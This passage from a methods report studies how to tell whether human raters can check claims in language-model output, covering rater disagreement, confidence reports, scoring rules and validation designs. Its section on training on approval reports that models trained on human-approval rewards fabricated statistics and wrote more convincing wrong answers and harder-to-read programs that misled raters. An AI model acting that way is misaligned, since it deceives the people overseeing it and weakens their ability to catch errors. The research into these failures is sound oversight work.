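If disagreement falls after the instructions change, that suggests raters had been applying different rules. It doesn't show that the new labels are right, as the guideline that placed Monica Lewinsky in the capital illustrates, or that the evidence was available to raters. If the bridge raters were told to mark every claim "correct" unless the source contradicted it, they would all accept the rivet count and still have no way to check it. Clearer instructions should therefore keep "looked and found nothing" as a separate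 answer.

The most direct test of checkability is to give raters more evidence and time. If one group disagrees about a bridge's rivets and a second group, given an engineering history of the bridge, agrees, the first group probably lacked something the second group had. It is best to test time and sources separately, because a claim that needs ten more minutes calls for a different remedy from one that needs another book. The researcher can also give some raters an equally long book that doesn't mention the rivets. If they agree just as much, the evidence about the rivets didn't cause the agreement.

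Raters who agree after being given a source haven't necessarily checked the claim. They may trust the source without finding the relevant passage, or all repeat the same error from it. Asking them to paste in the decisive passage helps with misplaced trust but not with errors in the source. A source also tells some raters what others already knew, so disagreement may fall only because the less informed raters changed their answers. That is still a finding about checkability, because whether a claim can be checked depends on the kind of rater.

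If disagreement doesn't fall when raters get a new source, the claim may still be uncheckable, because that source may not contain the answer either. When Song and colleagues searched further, most of their inconclusive claims stayed unresolved. In a study of paired texts and images, more evidence didn't reduce disagreement on average. Extra context didn't make Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters agree more either. A longer source can also give raters more sentences to disagree about.

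Disagreement that remains after all four changes could reflect values, taste, fixed habits or a fact that no available source records. The raters' comments and the share of abstentions can help distinguish these causes. Raters who differ over values will usually give reasons, while those who lack evidence should report that they found nothing.

### Three contested claims

Suppose a researcher tests three claims: the rivet count, the claim about skunks and the claim about the Security Council. Each version of a claim goes to ten new raters, who choose "correct" or "incorrect". The group that judges the original version judges it again a month later. A final group gets the new wording, instructions and evidence together. The table shows hypothetical disagreement scores:

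| Version | Rivets | Skunks | "Most states" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Original, same raters again | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reworded | 0.56 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Clearer instructions | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| More evidence and time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| All changes together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten raters, a six-to-four split gives 0.53 and a seven-to-three split gives 0.47, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. Testing one claim this way takes 50 raters and 60 judgments, so the procedure is better suited to a sample of contested claims. Averaging the results across that sample would also make them more reliable.

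The rivet claim fits the hypothesis, since raters disagree until they get a source with the count, and then they all agree. If four of the ten had also changed their labels at the second session, two in each direction, the split would have stayed at six to four, as one would expect if they were guessing.

The skunk claim needed clearer wording. The passage about Britain refutes the reworded version, "No country allows people to keep skunks as pets". Adding evidence without rewording the claim doesn't help, because a list of different countries' laws leaves raters just as unsure which country the claim is about. If the researcher had instead chosen "Canada does not allow people to keep skunks as pets", the passage would not have helped, and raters might have kept disagreeing for lack of evidence.

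Raters disagree about the "most states" claim for more than one reason. Those given only a reworded claim, "At least 97 of the 193 UN member states have said in an official speech that the Security Council lacks legitimacy", know what to count but don't have time to read the speeches. Those given only a collection of relevant quotations from the speeches have less to read, but without a clear rule they differ on whether a call for reform amounts to saying that the Council lacks legitimacy. Only the group given every change agrees. A researcher who tested each change only on its own would have wrongly concluded that neither the wording nor the missing evidence mattered.

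## What raters' reports of confidence add

Finding out why raters disagree about one claim can take 50 raters and several versions of the claim. Asking the original five how sure they are takes a few seconds each and may give part of the answer. If they split over the rivet count and all say they were guessing, they probably lacked evidence, whereas if they all say they were certain, something else probably divided them. But a single confidence scale may not distinguish being sure from having checked, and raters can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

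### Being sure and having checked

A rater can be sure of a label without having checked it. An engineer who once worked on the Forth Bridge might be certain about the rivets without opening the encyclopedia entry, and so might someone who simply trusts the model. A rater can also check and stay unsure. Suppose the entry mentions "more than six million" rivets. A careful reader may still wonder whether that supports "about 6.5 million". The specimen rating form already asks about both, but more exact wording would help to keep them apart:

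| What the researcher wants to know | Wording |
|---|---|
| How sure the rater is of the label | You chose "incorrect". How likely is it that you are right? Give a number from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain). |
| Whether the rater could check the claim | Did you find anything in the entry that settles whether the claim is true? Answer from what you found, not from how likely the claim seems. |

Raters' confidence in a label is easiest to confuse with their confidence about whether a claim is correct when "cannot tell" is one of the labels. A rater who reads the whole entry and doesn't find the count that the output gives can be certain that "cannot tell" is the right label. They would then report 100% confidence, the same as for a date like "1890" that they could check in the entry. The confidence question should therefore ask about the rater's best guess between "correct" and "incorrect".

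Percentages have a clearer meaning than points on a scale. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, asked 52 people 32 general knowledge questions with numerical answers. People rated their confidence from 1 ("very unsure") to 6 ("very sure"). Their answers were within 30% of the truth 80% of the time when they chose 6, 61% when they chose 5 and 47% when they chose 4, but accuracy was about the same at 1 and 2. Averaging such ratings treats these unequal steps as equal.

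In a second experiment, 59 people also saw another participant's answer and confidence. When that answer was close to their own, they tended to become more confident. This is another reason to hide raters' entries from one another. Researchers can't remove the model's influence in the same way, because raters have to see its answer to judge it.

### Paying for honest answers

Researchers sometimes pay a bonus for accurate confidence reports, but a badly designed bonus rewards exaggeration. Suppose a rater who reports confidence q, written as a fraction, earns q dollars if the label is right and 1 − q dollars if it is wrong. A rater who is 60% sure then earns the most on average by claiming to be 100% sure.

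A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which people do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. One common version, the quadratic rule, pays

1 − (1 − q)² if the label is right, and 1 − q² if it is wrong.

If the rater's true confidence is p, reporting q instead costs (q − p)² on average. For a rater who is 60% sure, the two rules compare as follows:

| Reported confidence | Average bonus, simple rule | Average bonus, quadratic rule |
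|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 60% | $0.52 | $0.76 |
| 80% | $0.56 | $0.72 |
| 100% | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The quadratic rule can discourage cautious raters from reporting their true confidence. Reporting 50% guarantees 75 cents, while reporting 60% pays 84 cents if the label is right and 64 cents if it is wrong. A cautious rater who is 60% confident may well prefer the certain 75 cents to a gamble worth one cent more on average. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* offers a way round this, in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. Reporting 60% would then give the rater an 84% chance of the prize if the label is right and a 64% chance if it is wrong. Anyone who wants the prize should maximise their overall chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk.

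Explaining this rule to people can make them less truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that information about the incentives increased false reports, which leaned towards the centre of the scale. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false when people had full information, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers. If raters behave the same way, a detailed explanation of the bonus would make them look less sure, and claims look harder to check, than they are. It is probably better to tell raters that honest reports give them the best chance of a bonus, and to leave out the formula.

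Any such bonus also requires someone to know the right answer, which is often impossible for the claims that matter here. Researchers can instead base the bonus on test claims with known answers, mixed unannounced among the others. *Double or Nothing* (2014) reports nine experiments with crowd workers whose pay depended on such questions. Some workers could skip questions, and others could state a confidence level. Both groups made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers under an ordinary payment rule, at a similar total cost. More confident answers were also more often right.

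Paying raters to abstain can make "cannot tell" a poor measure of checkability. Suppose a right answer earns ten cents, a wrong one nothing and "cannot tell" seven cents. Whatever they found in the source, raters who are less than 70% sure then earn more on average by abstaining, and those who are more sure earn more by answering, so abstention becomes a second report of confidence. If "cannot tell" earns nothing, raters earn more on average by guessing. Raters should therefore get the same pay whatever they say they found, and researchers can check those reports against the passages that raters paste in.

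### How sure raters are when they disagree

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) measured both disagreement and confidence, and varied the evidence raters saw. It used 225 natural language inference items whose texts were originally captions for photographs. In the text version, raters read a caption and decided whether it made a second sentence definitely true or definitely false, or chose "neutral" if the caption didn't give enough information. In the image version, they saw the photograph instead.

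The same five raters judged both versions of each item, always seeing the text first, with other items in between. Each time, they gave a label, a short reason and an answer from 1 to 6 to the question "How confident do you feel that you picked the correct label?" In all, 21 raters made 2,250 judgments.

| Split among the five raters | Text items | Mean confidence, text | Image items | Mean confidence, image |
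|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 105 | 5.39 | 92 | 5.41 |
| 4-1 | 68 | 4.94 | 68 | 5.00 |
| 3-2 | 39 | 4.67 | 46 | 4.76 |
| 3-1-1 | 9 | 4.82 | 11 | 4.69 |
| 2-2-1 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 | 4.62 |

Raters were slightly less confident on items where they disagreed. A randomly chosen unanimous text item would have higher average confidence than a 3-2 item about four times in five, given how widely the averages varied across items. Even on the 3-2 splits, raters averaged 4.67 out of 6. Riedler and colleagues take this as a sign that people can hold competing interpretations with confidence. But their scale mixes being sure with having evidence, since a rater who marks "neutral" with a confidence of 6 is very sure that the evidence is missing.

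The photographs did not clearly change the average amount of disagreement. Entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54 bits, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.01 to 0.15. Disagreement fell for 63 items, rose for 85 and stayed the same for 77. Three of the raters were researchers on the study, and leaving out their judgments reduced the average difference to almost zero.

A few items show why a photograph may not help. For one caption, about a dog playing with a football, raters judged the sentence that the dog is happy. Three chose "neutral" and two chose "true", and all five kept their labels after seeing the photograph, because it didn't settle what counts as evidence of a dog's mood. Another caption read "A man, a gun, and a dog", and all five raters agreed that it didn't establish that a hunter was posing with his dog, but they split 2-2-1 after seeing the photograph. Some thought the man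 was clearly shooting rather than posing, while one considered only that he was hunting. In a third item, raters' judgments of whether two snarling dogs were pit bulls depended on how well they knew the breed.

If raters disagreed mainly because they lacked evidence, one might expect the photographs to have brought them together. The result is some evidence against that view, but there are several reasons to be cautious. The raters were already unanimous on 105 of the text items, where disagreement could only stay at zero or rise. Disagreement fell for 63 of the other 120, but no group judged the captions twice, so it is hard to say how many of these would have fallen anyway. The photographs also replaced the captions instead of adding to them. And a photograph may give a lot of information without the fact that matters. For example, a picture of the Forth Bridge shows many rivets but wouldn't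 help anyone decide whether there are 6.5 million.

The 27 items on which all five raters switched together from one label to another are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Most captions had a "neutral" majority, so in many of these cases the raters probably agreed that the caption gave too little information to decide, and then that the photograph gave enough. These would be the study's clearest examples of missing evidence, but their disagreement score was zero both times.

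Judging what follows from a caption is also an imperfect substitute for checking facts, because the raters, like those in the earlier inference studies, had nothing to look up. "Neutral" was often the right answer. Someone checking the rivet count wants to know how many rivets the bridge has, and a source that doesn't mention the number leaves that question open.

### Why people are sure of the popular answer

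Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, began studying confidence because of an odd result. In the 1970s, he asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as Yoruba, with their English meanings. They did a little better than chance, which was not new, but they were also right more often when they felt more confident. They got 54% correct at the lowest confidence rating and 66% at the highest, though they had no obvious way to tell good guesses from bad ones in a language they had never heard.

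Koriat's explanation was that people were sure of the popular guess, which was usually right. When he added pairs that tended to mislead people, they were more confident in the popular guess even when it was wrong. He calls this the consensuality principle.

In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, and deliberately included many that he expected most people to get wrong. Students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He counted a question as having a clear majority if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer.

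| Majority answer | Questions | Correlation between a student's confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 35 | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 |
| Wrong | 13 | −0.24 |

On questions that most students got wrong, the more confident answers were less likely to be right. Students answered 22.9% of those 13 questions correctly, but their average confidence was 69.2%. The better-informed half of the group showed the same pattern as the rest.

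Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains the pattern by shared cues. To answer a question, a person calls to mind a few considerations, such as a fact, an association or a sense that one name sounds familiar. They choose the answer that most of these favour, and they feel more confident the more the considerations agree. People with similar experience each draw a different few considerations from much the same pool.

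Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney as the capital of Australia, and that each person draws seven at random. About 87% of people will choose Sydney. Of those, 38% will have drawn at least six that favour their answer, compared with 3% of those who choose Canberra. So people who choose the popular answer will be more confident on average, whether or not it is correct, even though they have never heard what anyone else thinks.

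In the 2008 study, students who gave the majority answer to a question were 70.9% sure on average, and those who gave the minority answer were 64.6% sure. Students were also more likely to repeat a majority answer than a minority answer when they retook the test (86.4% against 77.1%). A rater who gives the same confident answer twice may therefore just be drawing on the same cues both times. Koriat found similar patterns when people compared the lengths of lines and when they stated their social beliefs and attitudes.

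Settling disagreements by siding with the more confident rater can reduce accuracy when most people are wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had judged lines and shapes on their own, and for each item took the answer of whoever was more confident. This gave 85.9% correct answers on items that most people got right, against 82.5% for the better member of each pair, but only 19.9% against 26.6% on items that most people got wrong.

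People may make a similar mistake when they judge how reliable someone else is. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who get no feedback trust advisers who agree with them, especially on points where they feel sure. This works if the person and the adviser make mistakes independently, but leads to too much trust if they make the same ones. A rater who shares a misconception with a language model could come to trust the model too much for the same reason.

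Confidence still carries some information under the consensuality principle. Koriat deliberately included misleading questions, and on a more typical set the popular answer is usually right. His students' confidence also tracked the truth to some extent. When he compared questions with equally large majorities, confidence in the majority answer exceeded confidence in the minority answer by 15.8 percentage points if the majority was right, but by only 4.8 points if it was wrong. The students also answered from memory, whereas a rater may have just read the rivet count in a book. That rater is in much the same position as one of Koriat's participants, who was completely sure that the capital of Australia was Canberra because he had lived there.

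Raters who find nothing in their source are more like the other students. All five bridge raters see the same fluent sentence, with a precise number, after three correct statements. If those cues make the claim seem true, most raters will accept it and feel fairly sure. Experts can also be confidently wrong, and training a model on people's approval may make its errors more convincing.

When raters agree about a claim, their high confidence adds only weak evidence that the claim is checkable. Suppose that unanimity is three times as common among checkable claims as among uncheckable ones, and that high confidence is too. If the two were independent within each kind of claim, seeing both would make the odds that a claim is checkable nine times as high. But if raters are confident only because of the same cues that made them agree, the odds become only three times as high, as they would with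 unanimity alone.

### Disagreement and confidence together

Confidence is more useful for interpreting a disagreement score than for confirming it. The table gives the likeliest reading of each combination:

| Disagreement | Confidence | Example | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Raters split 3-2 on the rivet count and all say they are guessing. | The evidence is missing or takes too long to find. |
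| High | High | Raters split on "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", and both sides are certain. | Raters understand the claim differently or apply different standards. |
| Low | Low | All five accept the rivet count, but none is more than 55% sure. | Raters are guessing, and the same cue pushes them the same way. |
| Low | High | All five accept "It opened in 1890" and are certain. | Raters found the evidence, or they share a belief that they didn't check. |

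Reports of confidence add most when raters agree but are unsure, because the disagreement score is zero whether all five raters accept hesitantly or with certainty. When raters disagree and are sure, a developer should look at the wording and instructions before paying for a better source. But confident raters may also disagree because they read sources that contradict each other.

Disagreement among unsure raters fits the hypothesis best. But vague wording can also make raters unsure, so researchers should interpret the disagreement together with what the raters say they found.

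Raters who are unanimous and confident are the hardest to interpret. Five people without a source might all be certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they would show the same agreement and confidence as five people who had read that a bridge opened in 1890. Asking raters what they found, and asking to see the passage, can separate the two cases.

The line between high and low confidence depends partly on the rater, because some people rarely report confidence above 80% and others rarely report it below. Koriat therefore rescaled each person's reports to the same average and spread before comparing them. This adjustment works for raters who have judged a similar mix of claims, but it would be misleading if one rater had been given only the hard ones.

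Averaging raters' confidence can also hide the one rater who knows the answer. If four raters are guessing at 50% and the fifth is certain after seeing the rivet count in a museum, their average confidence is 60%, the same as if all five were 60% sure. Researchers should therefore keep each confidence report with that rater's label and what the rater found.

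## Content that raters cannot check but agree on

When five raters find nothing in their source about a claim, they still have to give a best judgment. If all five give the same one, the disagreement score is zero, and a developer who searches for disagreement will miss the claim. How much uncheckable content the developer misses this way depends on how raters judge claims when they have no evidence.

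### A model of default acceptance

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose that raters can't check a span, and that each of them accepts it with probability q, whether it is true or false. Two raters disagree when one accepts and the other rejects, which can happen in two ways, so the expected pairwise disagreement is

2q(1 − q).

For comparison, suppose another span is true and raters can check it, but 10% of them reject it by mistake. The same formula gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

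| Span | Share of raters who accept | Expected pairwise disagreement | Chance that five raters are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncheckable | 50% | 0.50 | 6% |
| Uncheckable | 70% | 0.42 | 17% |
| Uncheckable | 90% | 0.18 | 59% |
| Uncheckable | 95% | 0.095 | 77% |
| Checkable, judged with 90% accuracy | 90% | 0.18 | 59% |

If raters accept the uncheckable span 95% of the time, they disagree on it about half as much as on the checkable one. For the uncheckable span, the difference in acceptance between a true and a false version, D, is still 0.

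Suppose half of a model's spans are checkable spans of this kind and the other half are uncheckable. If raters judge the uncheckable spans by coin toss, 70% of the spans on which five raters disagree will be uncheckable, so disagreement is a useful guide to uncheckable content. If raters instead accept 95% of the uncheckable spans, that figure falls to 36%, less than the 50% a developer would get by picking spans at random.

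The model assumes that raters decide independently, so that once q is known, one rater's label gives no clue to another's. But raters all read the same text. A precise number may persuade nearly everyone on one span, and a clumsy phrase may put nearly everyone off on another. If two raters' labels on uncheckable spans have a correlation of ρ, the expected disagreement is

2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ),

where q is now the average acceptance rate. With an average of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, disagreement is 0.16 instead of 0.32. Uncheckable spans can therefore look less disputed than checkable ones even if raters reject a fifth of them. (Raters may also make the same mistakes on checkable spans, which would lower the disagreement there too.)

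### Specialists who accepted planted errors

Even specialists accept many false claims in their own fields. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check "deep research reports", long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web. The participants were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, who had all published peer-reviewed work as first authors. Each student wrote six research questions about their own specialism. AI systems wrote reports answering these questions, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

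The students judged about 40 sentences from each of 15 reports. Huang and colleagues favoured sentences that were important to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged as likely to be wrong. The 621 sentences included 143 hidden test claims whose answers the researchers already knew. The students knew about the tests and knew they had to pass them to get full pay.

Only 23 of the test claims were true. For the other 120, Huang and colleagues took a sentence from a report and planted an error in it. In one, they swapped the papers credited with two findings. In another, they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. A third sentence had listed persistence "among the factors" linked to better listening scores in language learners, and they made it the "primary factor".

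Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. At most 23 of the students' 56 mistakes can have been true claims that they rejected, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, and possibly as many as 56.

The test claims were mostly false, so the 60.8% does not show how well the students judged ordinary sentences. Among the sentences without planted errors, 27% were unsupported. Raters who accepted 90% of true claims and caught 55% of false ones would score about 61% on the test claims and 81% on a set with that mix, but they would miss nearly half of the errors in both.

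Huang and colleagues then had the students audit the work of AI agents that had checked the same claims. Where an agent disagreed with the current label, the student compared its evidence with the existing reasoning and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4% after the first round and 90.9% after the third, with a stronger agent in each round. The first round went as follows:

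| Student's original label | Agent's label | Test claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 64 | 64 |
| right | wrong | 23 | 19 |
| wrong | right | 40 | 32 |
| wrong | wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students corrected most of their mistakes when the agent had the right answer, and usually resisted the agent when it was wrong. But they corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the agent also made. Auditors who start from disagreement would have no reason to recheck those claims.

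The improvement suggests that the evidence existed but the students hadn't found it, or hadn't understood its importance, on their own. Under the resource definition, many of these claims were checkable only with more time or better search. However, no group of students rechecked the disputed claims without an agent's help, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The answers to the test claims seem sound, since the students later confirmed 99.3% of them after seeing how the researchers had made them.

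DeepFact can't show whether specialists disagree about the claims they get wrong, because each claim had only one specialist. Huang and colleagues considered it impractical to use several, since few people know enough about any one topic. In a pilot study, they noticed that a second rater from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first or reached the same superficial judgment. They warn that this "can inflate agreement without improving correctness". They give no figures, but the observation suggests that adding raters who know less about a subject could make claims they can't check look more settled.

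### Training on approval

If people approve what they can't check, training on their approval can produce more of it. Wen and colleagues tested this on answers to questions about long passages and on programs. For the questions, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

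Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. False acceptance rose with both reward models and on the programs:

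| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Zhu and colleagues later found that preference training also made a small open model's wrong answers harder for other language models to spot.

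The raters tried to check the answers but missed the errors, so they gave the same labels as raters who accept answers by default. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

When raters accept more wrong answers, their disagreement can rise or fall. If every wrong answer had the average chance of acceptance, the rise in acceptance from 46.7% to 70.2% would lower expected disagreement from 0.50 to 0.42. For the programs, the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% would increase it from 0.42 to 0.50. Training makes errors harder to detect from disagreement only once it pushes acceptance well past one half.

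Raters in Wen and colleagues' study also agreed about the programs more than correctness alone would explain. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs were correct, but 0.63 with one another. If correctness were all that the judgments had in common, they would have correlated with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Some of the extra agreement probably came from how raters checked the programs. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, so many raters could approve a program that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

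Raters also became more confident in wrong outputs after training. They rated the chance that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. On the questions, they gave a rating of 100% to more of the wrong answers. On the programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%, perhaps because raters knew that the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities, because their payment scheme was "not a proper scoring rule". On the questions, pay depended only on whether the judgment was right. On the programs, raters who reported full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, those who reported 75% earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and those who answered 50% earned $2. A rater with no idea could therefore expect $5 for claiming to be certain but only $2 for answering 50%. The scheme was the same before and after training, so it doesn't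 easily explain the rise in confidence, but it probably made raters look surer than they were.

A later review of the code casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models for the questions did not receive the passages. The model being trained received such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. It could therefore learn to make its answers sound right, but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

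Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training with one of the two reward models for the questions. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That problem also disappeared when they used the newer model but kept the missing and shortened passages, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the training on programs, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

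The review does not overturn the finding that people accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, but it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to what happens in well-run training. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the raters' information by design, because real raters often can't check a long source. On that reading, the experiment shows what can happen when the reward comes from a judge who can't check anything, which is close to the situation a checkability score is meant to detect.

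Wen and colleagues' raters judged whole answers and programs, so the results don't show which sentences the raters failed to check, or whether they would have caught more errors by rating each claim separately. Wen and colleagues suggest testing this more detailed kind of feedback.

### Cues that every rater sees

Independent raters can still accept the same false claim if the output gives them all the same reason to believe it. Koriat's consensuality principle, that people are most confident in the most popular answer, depends on cues in people's memory, but a language model's output can also contain such cues.

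Fabricated evidence is one kind of content that raters may agree on but cannot check. In Wen and colleagues' study, one question was about redirecting money towards open-access journals. The trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a rater agreed with it, citing those statistics. The model had also made up evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, which could mislead even raters who checked the passage.

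Raters also use consistency as a cue. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests. One wrong program passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its simpler layout made the error easy to find.

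Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites other research in which people often didn't open the sources a chatbot linked to. If the model attributes "6.5 million rivets" to an engineering journal, all five bridge raters may accept the number because of the reference, without reading the journal.

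Raters are also more likely to accept an answer that is long and looks complete. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. They sometimes marked down clear and complete answers for being too short, and they rarely objected to irrelevant details.

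One question in the study asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three raters reported the speculation as a problem. A disagreement score based on their reports would have been zero. With only three raters, all from one research group, the study can't show how common such lapses are, but the raters were experienced researchers who knew they were looking for errors.

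Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, all three raters gave the same score to a chatbot's answer about laws on AI in public schools. One thought the information was out of date, another that the answer was incomplete, and the third that it was off topic. Their agreement didn't mean that any of them had established the fault they saw. For a checkability score, five matching labels are therefore much stronger evidence when the raters also point to the same passage.

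### Agreement that the evidence is insufficient

Raters can also agree that they can't settle a claim, as Song and colleagues' raters did with 15 claims. Such agreement is evidence that the claim can't be checked with the source they had.

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested how reliably people make this judgment. They studied datasets for training fact-checking software, in which each claim is paired with evidence and labelled "support", "refute" or "not enough information". Dataset builders often create "not enough information" items by rule, for example by pairing a claim with a text that shares many of its words but isn't known to settle it, though it may.

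Qiu and colleagues audited 250 items of this kind, all based on scientific claims and paper abstracts. Two raters independently judged whether the evidence was insufficient, without seeing the original labels or how the items had been made. They then resolved their disagreements.

| Final judgment | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence truly insufficient | 223 | 89.2% |
| Evidence supports the claim | 14 | 5.6% |
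| Evidence refutes the claim | 13 | 5.2% |

The two raters gave the same label to 94.4% of the items before any discussion. Because most items were insufficient, they would have agreed on about 79% by chance, but they did much better than that (kappa = 0.732). In a second audit of 122 items, 96.7% were truly insufficient.

These raters agreed on insufficiency far more consistently than Thomson and Reiter's raters agreed on "not checkable". This is probably because they had only a fixed text to judge, as Lewis and colleagues' raters did. The bridge raters also have only a fixed text, one short encyclopedia entry, so if it gives no rivet count, most of them should be able to say so.

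The raters agreed much less about why the evidence was insufficient. When both judged it insufficient, they chose the same reason only 54.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.363. For example, the evidence might share only a broad topic with the claim, come close to settling it, or cover only part of it. A researcher who treated each reason as a separate label would therefore record a lot of disagreement about claims that the raters agreed they couldn't settle. It is better to count all these answers together in the abstention share and keep the reasons as comments.

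Under the resource definition, when raters agree that the evidence is insufficient, they are judging only the evidence they saw. In 114 cases, Qiu and colleagues paired the same claim first with evidence that settled it and then with evidence that didn't. Careful raters can also make the same mistake, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both of their raters may have missed support or refutation that the evidence only implied.

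The specimen rating form can separate several kinds of unanimity that look the same in the disagreement score. In each row below, all five raters give "correct" as their best judgment:

| What the raters do | Disagreement | What they report finding | Passage they paste in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up "1890" and find it | 0 | support | the sentence with the date |
| Accept the rivet count without opening the entry | 0 | did not look | none |
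| Search the entry for the rivet count, find nothing and guess | 0 | nothing that settles it | none |
| Accept the rivet count because the model cites a journal | 0 | support | the model's citation |

Only the third row has a high abstention share. Identifying the second case depends on raters admitting that they didn't look, although the log of how long they had the entry open can be used to identify some who don't admit it. Software can detect the fourth by searching the entry for the pasted text. But if all five raters read the entry and overlooked the rivet count, their forms would look like those in the third row, and someone would have to reread the entry to tell the two cases apart.

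## Testing the signal against an independent measure

Someone who has not seen the raters' answers can reread the encyclopedia entry and check whether it gives the rivet count. Doing this for every span produces a measure of checkability that does not depend on the raters' disagreement or their success at catching the model's errors. A researcher can then compare disagreement with this measure, span by span.

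### Steps of a validation study

The study needs two groups of people. Raters judge the claims in the usual way, and checkers measure the criterion.

1. Choose about 200 claims from at least 40 of the model's outputs, and set aside some other outputs for practice.
2. Have ten raters complete the rating form for each claim, all with the same source and time limit. Compute the disagreement score, the abstention share and the average confidence.
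3. Use the practice outputs to decide which scores will count as a flag, such as any disagreement score above 0.4. Fix this rule before anyone measures the criterion.
4. Give the claims to checkers who can't see the ratings, and have them measure how checkable each claim is.
5. Count how many uncheckable and checkable claims each signal flagged.
6. Repeat the count separately for true and false claims.
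7. Resample whole outputs to get uncertainty intervals.

Rating is likely to be a large part of the cost. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters judged about 25 model-written sentences an hour. At that pace, ten ratings for each of 200 claims would take about 80 hours.

Most of a model's claims are true, so a random sample may contain too few false ones to compare separately. To avoid this, Wilde and colleagues chose test claims so that 20% were unsupported. A researcher who does the same has to reweight the results to match the original mix of claims before reporting overall figures.

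Claims that people find unclear should stay in the study, because they include some of the claims that matter most in a test of checkability. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which compares people's judgments with an automatic check of model-written accounts of data, follows a common practice of leaving such items out of its agreement figures. Opinions should form a separate group. Of the 52 chatbot turns that Lewis and colleagues newly judged unverifiable, 18 were mainly subjective statements or expressions of uncertainty, which better sources wouldn't settle.

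### Tracing claims to evidence

The most direct criterion counts a claim as checkable if the raters' source supports or contradicts it. Two checkers read the whole source with no time limit, decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, and paste in the decisive passage.

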